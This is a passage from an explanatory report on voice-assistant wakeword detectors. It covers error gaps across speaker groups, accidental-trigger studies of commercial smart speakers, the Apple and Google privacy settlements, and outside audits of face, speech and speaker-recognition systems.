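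The small test set had 20 women and 27 men. The results below are F1 scores, which don't separate false accepts from false rejects. If every recording counted here contains the wakeword, the scores fit whole numbers of errors, so readers can estimate how many errors are behind each score. The last column gives the scores after the team changed the training method.

| Speaker group | Recordings | F1 | Errors this implies | F1 after the change |
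|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 296 | 0.9863 | 8 | 0.9828 |
| Women | 204 | 0.9825 | 7 | 0.9851 |
| Aged 21–30 | 115 | 0.9956 | 1 | 0.9880 |
| Aged 31–40 | 118 | 0.9828 | 4 | 0.9828 |
| Aged 41–50 | 265 | 0.9827 | 9 | 0.9847 |
| Central southern Spain | 278 | 0.9873 | about 7 | 0.9835 |
| Southern Spain | 84 | 0.9818 | 3 | 0.9818 |
| Northern Spain | 70 | 0.9781 | 3 | 0.9781 |
| Non-native speakers | 39 | 0.9870 | 1 | 0.9870 |

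The detector scored 0.0038 higher for men than for women, a gap López and colleagues call "small but measurable". It amounts to one or two recordings. If the detector had caught one more wakeword from a woman, the score for women would have been 0.9851 and most of the gap would have disappeared. With two more, it would have been 0.9876, higher than the score for men.

If the errors were all misses, the detector missed 2.7% of wakewords from men and 3.4% from women. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 percentage points, even before accounting for each person having made several recordings. The data therefore can't show whether the detector works better for men, better for women or equally well for both.

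The age gap of 0.0129 is the largest in the study, but it too is fragile, because the detector made only one error with speakers in their twenties. A second would have reduced the gap by a third. The good score for non-native speakers is based on four people.

The change in the last column is called frequency masking. In a fifth of the training recordings, the software blanks out a random band of frequencies so that the model can't rely too heavily on one part of the voice. Masking is attractive because developers don't need to know anything about the speakers to use it. The team reports in the text that masking cut the gap by 39.94% for sex, 83.65% for age and 40.48% for accent, but the scores in their tables imply cuts of about 40% for sex, 60% for age and 3% for accent.

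The paper defines the gap as the largest difference between any two groups, but the higher figures seem to come from comparing only the two groups that were furthest apart at the start. For accent, the gap between central southern and northern Spain fell by about 41%. For age, the published scores show a 74% reduction in the gap between speakers aged 21–30 and 41–50. One of those scores, an F1 of 0.9880, may be a misprint, because no whole number of errors in 115 wakewords produces it. Three missed wakewords would give 0.9868, and the reduction between those two age groups would then be exactly 83.65%. Even with that correction, the age gap as the paper defines it fell by only 69%.

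A more serious problem is that the gaps shrank mostly because the detector got worse for some speakers. Among the age groups, the lowest score rose only from 0.9827 to 0.9828, and nearly all of the reduction came from the detector getting worse for people in their twenties. None of the accent groups improved, and speakers from central southern Spain did slightly worse. Women gained a little, but men lost more, and the gap reversed.

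The team tried several other methods, with equally erratic results. One cut the gap for sex by 88% but widened the gap for accent by 40%. Since a couple of recordings can produce changes this large, the study can't show which method works best. The team describes the results as indicative and warns about the small number of speakers.

### Accents and children

A larger difference appears between children and adults. Labrador, Zhu and colleagues tested a detector for "Okay Google" and "Hey Google" in *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information* (2023). Most of the team worked at Google, and the first author was an intern there. Outside suppliers had recorded people reading prompts in four English-speaking countries, half of them close to the microphone and half further away.

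The team reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the decision threshold where the false accept rate equals the false reject rate.

| Speakers | All ages | Under 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 1.93% | 3.59% |
| United States | 3.74% | 4.98% |
| India | 3.31% | 3.70% |
| Australia | 0.78% | 1.07% |
| Great Britain | 0.60% | 1.85% |

The detector did worse on children in every country, and in Britain its error rate for them was three times the overall rate. The differences between countries are harder to explain. The error rate was highest for speakers in the United States, which would be surprising for an American company's product if accent were the main cause. The recordings may also have differed in noise or equipment.

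Equal error rate is also a poor predictor of how well a detector works in a home. Each group's rate is measured at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally likely for that group, but a device normally uses one threshold for everybody. If children's voices tend to get lower scores, a threshold that suits adults will give children a higher false reject rate than their equal error rate.

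Labrador and colleagues tested whether the detector would improve with a sample of the user's voice, such as the phrases people record when they set up a phone. The sample reduced the error rate from 1.93% to 1.88% overall and from 3.59% to 3.38% for children, whose error rate was still about 1.8 times the overall rate. The first version of this model had an error rate of 39.54% for users who had skipped the set-up. The team reduced this to 2.03% by leaving the voice sample out of some training examples.

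Apple has published less about accents. Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning*, write that wakeword detectors typically do worse with accented speakers, but the two papers they cite for this are about transcribing speech, not detecting wakewords. Their own test used 72 speakers, half of them men and half women. Their method, given five samples of each user's voice, lowered the rate of false rejects from 3.8% to 2.37%, at one false accept per 100 hours. They don't break down the results by accent or sex, so it isn't clear whether the method helped accented speakers, whom they had given as the reason for it.

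### Speech impairments

The biggest gap in any of these studies is for people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slow, quiet or unclear. Its causes include cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease. Some people with these conditions also find it hard to use a keyboard or a switch, so they depend on voice control more than most people do.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, recorded 21 people with dysarthria and 25 without it saying ten Mandarin wakewords. They first trained a detector only on speakers without dysarthria, then adapted it using recordings of 13 people with the condition. Finally, they adapted it again to each test speaker using three minutes of that person's speech.

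| Detector | Test speakers | False rejects | False accepts (share of other recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on typical speech | 2 without dysarthria | 0% | 1.5% |
| Trained on typical speech | 6 with dysarthria | 37.1% | 16.3% |
| Adapted to dysarthric speech | The same 6 | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Adapted to each speaker | The same 6 | 8.3% | 5.6% |

The test had only eight speakers, and zero misses for two people doesn't prove that the true miss rate is zero. But one or two recordings couldn't account for a difference of 37 percentage points. The first detector also had both more misses and more false alarms with dysarthric speech, so changing its threshold would not have made it work as well for these speakers as for the rest.

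The microphone was about 20 centimetres away in a quiet room, so these figures don't include the effect of distance or household noise. Some failures had recognisable causes. One speaker paused for breath mid-phrase, and another grew quieter towards the end and drew out the sounds.

An average for people with dysarthria would also hide a lot of variation. The clearer a person's speech, the better the first detector worked for them. Adapting it to dysarthric speech in general helped two people with moderately clear speech the most, but made it work less well for the person with the clearest speech. Even the personal version did relatively badly for the person with the least clear speech.

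Later in 2024, *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) reported much better results for one entry to a challenge on dysarthric wakewords. After customisation for each speaker, the system had 0.5% false rejects and 0.32% false accepts. The test recordings were probably different, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from what developers train their models on rather than from a limit on what a detector can recognise.

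These studies describe wakeword problems for people who stutter but don't measure how often they occur. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, cite an earlier study in which 11 people who stutter kept diaries about using a smart speaker at home. Some of them had trouble with particular sounds, including those in "OK Google". The Apple team used its own recordings of 91 people who stutter to measure how often an assistant cut them off before they had finished and how well it transcribed them. Both happen only after the device has woken or the person has pressed a button, so they don't show how well it detects the wakeword. None of these studies gives a wakeword result for Deaf speakers.

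### Devices that people can buy

None of the figures above measures how often a commercial smart speaker misses its wakeword. The Google figures come closest, but they are for a research model tested on recordings. Gao and colleagues say they couldn't use their recordings on commercial products, which respond to different wakewords, so they used the detector trained on typical speech as a stand-in.

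*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, an outside team's study of commercial smart speakers, reported no noteworthy difference between female and male voices in how often they woke the devices by mistake. This result doesn't show whether the devices miss wakewords equally often for both. A detector that gives women's voices lower scores would miss more of their wakewords and, if anything, wake by mistake less often.

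Companies can measure false rejects in real homes, even though customer data leave them out. *Multi-task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection* (2020) describes how Apple researchers had people use devices at home with extra recording switched on. The devices saved sounds that scored well below the normal threshold, and the users reviewed the recordings themselves. This gave the company nearly unbiased rates of false rejects and false accepts. The participants included children, so the company could have calculated a separate rate for them, but the paper's results compare models, not speaker groups.

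Outsiders don't need any of this equipment to test a wakeword detector. They can buy a smart speaker, ask volunteers to say the wakeword 20 times each and count how often the device responds. A gap as large as the one for dysarthria would show up quickly. Surprisingly, nobody seems to have published such a test, though a medical journal or consumer organisation may have.

### Did it take outsiders to find the gaps?

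The MLPerf Tiny results have no breakdown by speaker. Toussaint and colleagues describe their 2021 paper as the first to examine how these audio settings affect fairness, and Toussaint was at Delft University of Technology. These facts support parts of a common account, that wakeword detectors did well on their benchmarks for years until academics tested them on different speakers and found that they were biased.

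But two of the four authors worked at Nokia Bell Labs, the research arm of a telecoms company, and the first author did the work as an intern there. They also trained their own models on public data rather than auditing anyone's product. They found that ordinary engineering choices can produce a gap, but their results don't show whether Alexa or Siri has one.

The studies of voice assistants' actual wakewords came from the companies that make the assistants. Telefónica tested its own detector by sex, age and accent, and Google's researchers tested theirs by country and age. Amazon's Alexa team also looked for gaps between speakers, but *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) covers how well the assistant transcribes speech, not how well it detects its wakeword. The clearest result from outside the big voice-assistant companies is the one for dysarthria,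 from a team of university researchers and a speech-data company.

So people didn't have to be outsiders to find these gaps. In each study of speaker groups, somebody had noted who was speaking and then calculated the results for each group. For Speech Commands, that meant labelling more than 100,000 recordings.

Relying on companies to report gaps between speakers still carries a risk. The Telefónica and Google papers each present a way to reduce the gap they report. This is normal in engineering research, but it means the public mostly hears about gaps that a company knows how to reduce. A company that found a gap it couldn't reduce would have little reason to publish the result.

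## How often do devices wake when nobody called them?

Researchers can test a commercial device for false accepts without volunteers by playing it hours of speech that doesn't contain the wakeword and counting how often it wakes. Two university teams published large tests like this in 2020. In the larger one, the worst device woke about once every hour and a half of audio, and the best English-language device about once every 35 hours.

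Both teams tested software from 2019 and 2020. Companies can change a detector with an update, so the figures may not hold for devices on sale now.

### Thirteen days of audio

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, by Lea Schönherr and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, covered 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. Seven used English wakewords: four Amazon Echo Dots, each set to a different word, and one speaker each with the assistants of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Of the other four, three were Chinese and one was German.

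The team put the speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each one's indicator light. They then played 13 24-hour samples twice each, taken from five TV series, four US news programmes and four collections of recorded speech. When a speaker lit up, they replayed that passage ten times to see whether it would light up again. Two people then independently checked that nobody had said the wakeword or a related word such as "Alexander".

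| Wakeword | False accepts in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per false accept |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3.1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3.9 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 4.7 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 14 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 35 |

Many of the triggers sounded like the wakeword. "A lesson" woke the Alexa device, "commuter" woke "Computer", "OK, cool" woke the Google speaker and "a city" woke Siri. Names also woke devices, such as "Montana" for Cortana. Two triggers were noises rather than speech. A car horn in *The Simpsons* woke "Alexa", and a ringing phone in *New Girl* woke "Amazon".

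A wakeword that works in one language can be a poor choice in another. German weather forecasters often say "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which the detector tends to confuse with "Amazon". The Mandarin for "big brother", *dàgē*, often woke the "Echo" device.

The counts above are from the 2020 version of the study, which came with a dataset of more than 1,000 triggers. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), came with more than 350.

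### Searching a dictionary for false wakewords

Playing television only reveals triggers that happen to come up in the script. The team therefore also searched for them systematically, using a pronouncing dictionary that lists the individual sounds in more than 130,000 English words. They measured how far each word is from the wakeword by the changes needed to turn one into the other:

L = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

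Here S is the number of sounds swapped, D the number dropped and I the number added. N is the number of sounds in the wakeword, and s, d and i are weights for the three kinds of change.

To find good weights, the researchers had Google's text-to-speech software read 50,000 words to the devices in ten voices, which produced 826 triggers. The best weights were 1.46 for swapping a sound, 1.30 for dropping one and 0.24 for adding one. An extra sound therefore affects the detector much less than a wrong or missing one.

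"Alexa" has six sounds, roughly A-L-E-K-S-A. "A lesson" drops the K and adds an N, so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24) / 6, or about 0.26. "Election", one of Amazon's examples, swaps two sounds and adds one, so its distance is (2 × 1.46 + 0.24) / 6, or about 0.53. The full method also weights each sound, so swapping two similar vowels can add less to the distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant.

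Of the 100 words closest to "Computer" by the weighted measure, 32 woke the device, compared with 17 of the 100 closest by an unweighted count of changes. For "Alexa", the figures were 24 and 9. This was a fair test because the team set the weights for each wakeword using the other wakewords. But the weighted measure did worse than the unweighted count for "Cortana", and the team had kept only the 255 of 826 triggers that a measure of this kind could in principle explain.

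The method also worked on phrases from recorded dinner conversations. "Fresh parmesan" woke the "Amazon" device and "my cereal" woke Siri. A developer could run the same search before releasing a product, and it would be much quicker than playing weeks of television.

### How much the second check stops

Schönherr and colleagues also broke into an older Amazon Echo and decrypted its messages to Amazon's servers. The device's decision threshold is normally 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but drops to 0.43 while the device plays music or is in a call. A score between 0.1 and the threshold counts as a near miss, and the device uploads no audio.

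For many wakewords, the cloud check caught only about half of the false accepts. Microsoft's check let through just 8 of 197. As a result, the Cortana speaker, which was the worst of the English-language devices at the first stage, was one of the best after the second. These figures are estimates, because the team mostly assumed the servers had accepted a sound if the device's light stayed on for more than two seconds.

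Even when Amazon's servers correctly rejected a sound, the Echo had already sent them at least one to two seconds of audio. If the servers also misidentified the sound as the wakeword, the device could easily send ten seconds or more.

### Television dialogue in Boston and London

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix series twice at Northeastern University in Boston and twice at Imperial College London. The 134 hours contained just over a million words of dialogue.

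The team detected activations in three ways. A camera recorded the devices' lights, the users' Amazon and Google accounts listed the recordings, and a computer looked for bursts of network traffic. Software then searched the subtitles for the wakeword, and the team counted any activation without it as a false accept. The camera and the account histories agreed in at least 96% of cases. In three cases, the traffic suggested that a device had sent audio, but the account history had no entry for it.

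Dubois and colleagues report that in Boston, the Cortana speaker had 54 false accepts (0.40 an hour), a second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53 (0.40 an hour), and Apple's HomePod had 51 (0.38 an hour). The highest rate for a single series was 0.95 an hour, for the "Echo" device during *Riverdale*.

The published hourly rates are somewhat too high for a device that hears each programme once, because the team counted every sound that woke a device in either of the two rounds. The average for one round is between half the published rate and the full rate, which is 0.2 to 0.4 wakes an hour for the Cortana speaker.

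The range is wide because the devices behaved inconsistently. When the team replayed the passages, usually ten more times, most triggers woke the device in less than a quarter of all runs. Only about a fifth of the Google speaker's triggers woke it more than three-quarters of the time. A user who repeats a phrase to find out why the device woke will therefore often get no reaction. Slight differences in the sound reaching the microphone may explain the inconsistency. Three months later, the Echo Dots woke less often to the same passages, possibly because Amazon had adjusted its detector.

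The median false accept lasted 4 seconds or less, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough for about 22 words at the dialogue's average pace. The longest lasted 43 seconds and happened only once.

The subtitles also contained 60 uses of the word "computer", and only 12 woke a device set to that word. The researchers suspect that manufacturers try to make devices ignore a wakeword spoken out of context. If so, ignoring the other 48 was mostly correct, since no character was talking to a smart speaker.

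### Why the rate depends on the audio

Apple's HomePod was the best English-language device in the German study, with one false accept in 35 hours, but one of the worst in Dubois's study, with one about every 2.6 hours. The studies used different programmes, rooms, software versions and counting rules. The German team discarded sounds that did not wake the device again when retested, while Dubois's team kept them.

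Even within one study, the choice of audio can reverse a ranking. The table shows Schönherr and colleagues' results for two of the devices they tested.

| Audio | Hours | False accepts, "Alexa" | False accepts, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV series | 120 | 31 | 3 |
| US news | 96 | 22 | 2 |
| Books and newspaper text read aloud | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| Volunteers reading for Common Voice | 24 | 10 | 11 |
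| Dinner parties | 24 | 1 | 7 |
| Noise without speech | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When text was read aloud, the Google device never woke by mistake, while the Alexa device did so 36 times, or about once every 80 minutes. At dinner parties, the Alexa device did better, with one false accept to the Google device's seven, though chance might explain that smaller difference. It can't explain the difference with read text. None of the 11 speakers woke during the six hours of noise, so a company that tested only with noise could report a perfect score. By the rule of three, six hours without a false accept would still be consistent with a rate of one every two hours.

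The ranking of shows also depends on whether false accepts are counted per hour or per word. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, *The West Wing* caused the most per hour, 4.26 across all devices, because its characters talk so much. *Narcos* caused about 2.8 per hour but the most per word, 6.21 for every 10,000 words compared with about 4.9 for *The West Wing*. Much of the dialogue in *Narcos* is in Spanish, and the researchers think unclear or foreign speech makes false accepts more likely. People who speak English with a strong accent may therefore have more of their conversations recorded, although the study didn't test this directly.

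Silence in a test recording lowers the measured rate further. Suppose a device wakes by mistake 0.4 times per hour of speech and never when the room is quiet. In a 24-hour recording with 8 hours of speech, it will average 0.13 false wakes per hour, a third of its rate during speech.

### What an hourly rate means over a year

A rate of one false accept in ten hours sounds low. But if a device hears speech for eight hours a day, the total over a year is

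0.1 × 8 × 365 = 292

or between five and six a week. In a home with two hours of speech a day, it would be 73. The HomePod's two results would give about 84 a year by the German team's count and up to 1,100 by the other, while the limit in MLPerf Tiny's streaming test would allow about 70,000.

Small rates also add up across customers. Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If all of them had been in use and each had woken by mistake 292 times a year, the total would have been about 29 billion mistaken wakes a year.

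### Did the companies already know?

The companies probably had much of this information. Apple estimated its false accepts every week but didn't publish the rates. Amazon has checked wakewords on its servers since 2017, so it could have counted how often the servers rejected a device's detection. That count would have been too low, since the servers missed about half of the mistakes in the German test.

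Google's logs could also show what share of activations were mistakes, though not how many occurred per hour. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Modified Sampling Protocol* required Google to draw 260,000 requests at random from its logs for a lawsuit. Google had to choose one day in each of 26 quarters, take 10,000 requests from that day that had started with a detected wakeword, and count how many had no wakeword in the system's best guess at what the person said. The plaintiffs had first wanted more than 20 million requests, and Google had offered 12,500.

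The public may never see the most useful documents. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion* (2022), from the same court, sealed dozens of Google's internal files, most of them about how the Assistant works. Google argued that competitors could exploit the information and that it would be misleading without context. The order doesn't show whether the files contain false-accept rates.

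None of this shows that the companies had compared false accepts by accent, language or type of household. They may have measured an overall rate without publishing it, and never measured the rate for each group.

The companies responded publicly to 2019 news reports that their workers were listening to users' recordings. Schönherr and colleagues note that many companies paused this work, and that Google introduced a setting in April 2020 that lets users make the detector less sensitive. This gives users some control over the decision threshold, but they have to choose a setting without knowing either error rate.

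### The lawsuits

Users sued both Apple and Google in 2019 over recordings that the assistants had made by mistake. Both companies eventually settled without admitting wrongdoing.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |
| Final approval | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Payments | Up to $20 per device, for at most five devices | About $18 to $56 for buyers; about $2 to $10 for people recorded by mistake |

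The Apple case covered US owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple had obtained through an unintended activation. A judge first approved the settlement on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the amended order, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), on 22 September. Apple did not acknowledge wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025).

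Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain what it stores from users who opt in to sharing recordings, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Fortune (2025) reported that the users' lawyers had estimated Apple could be liable for roughly $1.5 billion at trial, about 16 times the settlement.

In the Google case, the plaintiffs cited the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS, which had reviewed more than 1,000 Assistant recordings and identified 153 conversations that began with a false accept. The two sides filed their settlement in January 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reported that Google denied wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, writes that the judge approved it on 13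 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Google didn't have to pay until the court entered a formal judgment.

Because both cases ended in settlements, no court decided how often the devices had woken by mistake or whether that broke the law. Before the Google settlement, the judge let only device buyers sue as a group and refused to certify a group of users who were recorded after a false accept. The settlement covers both groups, but buyers will receive several times as much.

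## What have outside audits of other systems found?

Researchers have found large failures in software that analyses faces, transcribes speech, recognises speakers and predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The face and sepsis software did much better in later outside tests, after the companies released new versions. The original audits date from 2017 to 2022, so they don't describe the versions on sale today.

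| System | Public figure before the audit | What the audit measured | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis (Microsoft, IBM, Face++) | None in the companies' documentation | Errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men | All three companies released better versions within about six months |
| Speech transcription (five companies) | Google: 4.9% of words wrong | 35% for Black speakers, 19% for white speakers | Google said it was already working on the problem |
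| Speaker recognition (two VoxCeleb models) | Overall scores | An error cost for Indian women 2.6 times the overall figure | The researchers released their test software |
| Sepsis prediction (Epic) | AUC of at least 0.76 | AUC of 0.63 | A new model in 2022 reached 0.82 to 0.92 in a later test |

### Face analysis

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three face analysis products that label a photo as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ (*Gender Shades*, 2018). None of the companies gave results on existing benchmarks in their documentation. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the audit of Microsoft's product wasn't entirely external.

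The two researchers first checked who was in the existing test sets. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the three darkest types as "darker". Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could label in Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

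They then built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, and 21.3% of the people were darker-skinned women. The people in the portraits faced the camera in good light, so error rates on ordinary photos would probably be higher.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
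|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A breakdown by skin type alone would have missed much of this. Face++ was wrong about 16.5% of darker-skinned people: 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the error rates for that group have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, and chance can't explain the gap.

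The older benchmarks would have hidden most of these errors. If Face++ had made errors at the same rates on a test with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been

0.044 × 34.5% + 0.160 × 0.7% + 0.202 × 6.0% + 0.594 × 0.8% = 3.3%

instead of 10.0%. The same calculation gives 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM.

Poor photos could have caused some of the errors, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the portraits from South Africa, which were the most consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group but none of the darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain the errors either. The researchers suggest that dark skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

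The decision threshold may also have contributed. The companies set the score that separated "female" from "male", and customers couldn't change it. If a system labels darker-skinned faces "male" whenever their scores fall near the threshold, it will misclassify the women among them but not the men. Wakeword detectors have a similar trade-off between false accepts and false rejects.

In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already reported that nine algorithms were each 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. NIST also looked at ethnicity, using country of origin as a stand-in, but none of the ten countries it used was in Africa or the Caribbean.

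### Did the audit lead to fixes?

The auditors sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with no company named, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its system, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
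|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not in the audit | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not in the audit | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The audited companies improved a lot without losing overall accuracy. But the study doesn't prove that the audit caused the changes, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. The first audit had no figures for Amazon and Kairos, so the comparison can't show whether those two companies had been improving at the same rate. IBM's update also came so quickly that the company may already have been working on it.

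Other evidence does suggest that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and the improvements were largest for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Microsoft also described changes to its training data and testing, according to Communications of the ACM. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, because none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem. The audit probably sped up the fixes at IBM and Microsoft, but the case for Face++ is weaker because the company said little in public, at least in English.

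IBM reported more progress than an outside audit found. The company ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, which excludes many of the faces the software is most likely to get wrong. A customer who needed an answer for every photo would have seen an error rate much closer to 16.97%.

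The products may also have improved less than their scores did. The auditors hadn't given the companies the test photos, but the original paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the photo set and tune its software to those photos. A second balanced test with photos of different people would have settled whether this had inflated the scores.

Fixing a system's errors on one task doesn't fix them on a related one. In 2019, NIST published tests of 189 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

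In June 2020, during protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it wouldn't let police use its facial recognition until Congress regulated the technology. The protests were the immediate cause, though campaigners and politicians had been citing the audit for two years.

### Speech transcription

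Speech companies did publish accuracy figures. Google announced in 2017 that its word error rate had fallen to 4.9%, from 8.5% a year earlier, according to the technology site Built In. The word error rate compares the software's text with a correct transcript:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "and my mother was a" and the software writes "and my brother was", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

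*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The team used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by age, sex and length. The clips averaged 17 seconds and totaled 19.8 hours.

On average, the five systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. More than half of the words were wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers but in only 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. The averages therefore greatly understate the gap for people who need a usable transcript.

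The published standard errors are under half a percentage point, but they seem to have been calculated as if every clip were independent, even though each speaker contributed dozens. After correction for repeated recordings with a ρ of 0.1, the margin of error on the 16-point gap is still only about 2 points.

### Sounds or words?

Transcription software of this kind has an acoustic model, which matches sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which one caused the difference between the groups. The systems could produce 98% to 99% of the words each group used, so vocabulary wasn't the cause.

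The companies' language models weren't public, so the team tested three that were, including GPT-2. On average, these models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better, probably because those speakers used fewer different words. This was true even though the models poorly predicted some grammar of African American Vernacular English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor".

The best evidence comes from 206 pairs of identical short phrases, one spoken by a Black speaker and the other by a white speaker of the same sex and about the same age.

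| Company | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The gap remained even when the speakers said the same words, so the acoustic models were probably at fault. The team thinks the likely cause is too few recordings of Black speakers in the companies' training data. The paper describes the error rates as about twice as high for Black speakers. That is true of four companies, but Google's ratio was closer to 1.5.

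Google's 11% error rate for white speakers is also more than double the rate it had announced in 2017. The two tests used different speech, so the announced rate may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to how well the software would handle a recorded conversation.

The study's main weakness is that all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. Differences among the Black speakers help address this. The team counted the features of African American Vernacular English per word in 150 clips.

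| Place | Dialect features per 100 words | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California (white speakers) | Not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California (white speakers) | Not counted | 15% |

Error rates rose with the number of dialect features, and the Black speakers in Rochester, who used few of them, had almost the same error rate as the white speakers in Sacramento. The Princeville results are less convincing because linguists recorded those interviews on cassette tape in 2004, but the Washington interviews were digital recordings from 2016 and still had far more errors than the Californian ones.

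Scientific American sent queries about the findings, and only Google replied in time for publication. A spokesperson said the company had been working on recognising variations in speech for several years, but gave no error rates, so outsiders could not check the claim. Koenecke's team put its data and code online, so other researchers can run the same comparison on newer systems.

### Speaker recognition

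Speaker recognition software identifies who is talking rather than what they are saying. Phones and call centres use it to check people's identity, and in Mexico pensioners can use it to prove by phone that they are still alive. If the software rejects a pensioner's voice, that person may have to travel to an office, and if it accepts the wrong voice, a stranger gains access.

In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Hutiri and Ding (2022) examined the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, one of the field's best-known benchmarks. The challenge uses YouTube clips of celebrities and had received several hundred entries in three years. Its metrics summarise each system's performance for all speakers together.

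The clips come from 1,251 people, of whom about 64% are American and 55% are men. The smallest of the benchmark's three test sets contains the 40 people whose names start with E. Hutiri and Ding consider it too small for a valid evaluation. It probably isn't a random sample of the speakers either, because names reflect language and culture.

The two researchers downloaded a large and a small model that the challenge had released as starting points for entrants. For each group of speakers, they calculated a cost:

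cost = 0.05 × (rate of rejecting the right person) + 0.95 × (rate of accepting the wrong one)

They set one threshold for everybody at the point where the overall cost was lowest, then divided each group's cost by the overall cost. A result above 1 means the model works worse for that group than overall. The table shows some of the results for the large model on the hardest test set, in which the two voices always belong to people of the same sex and nationality.

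| Group | Speakers | Cost compared with overall |
|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.84 |
| US women | 368 | 0.92 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.95 |
| UK women | 88 | 1.46 |
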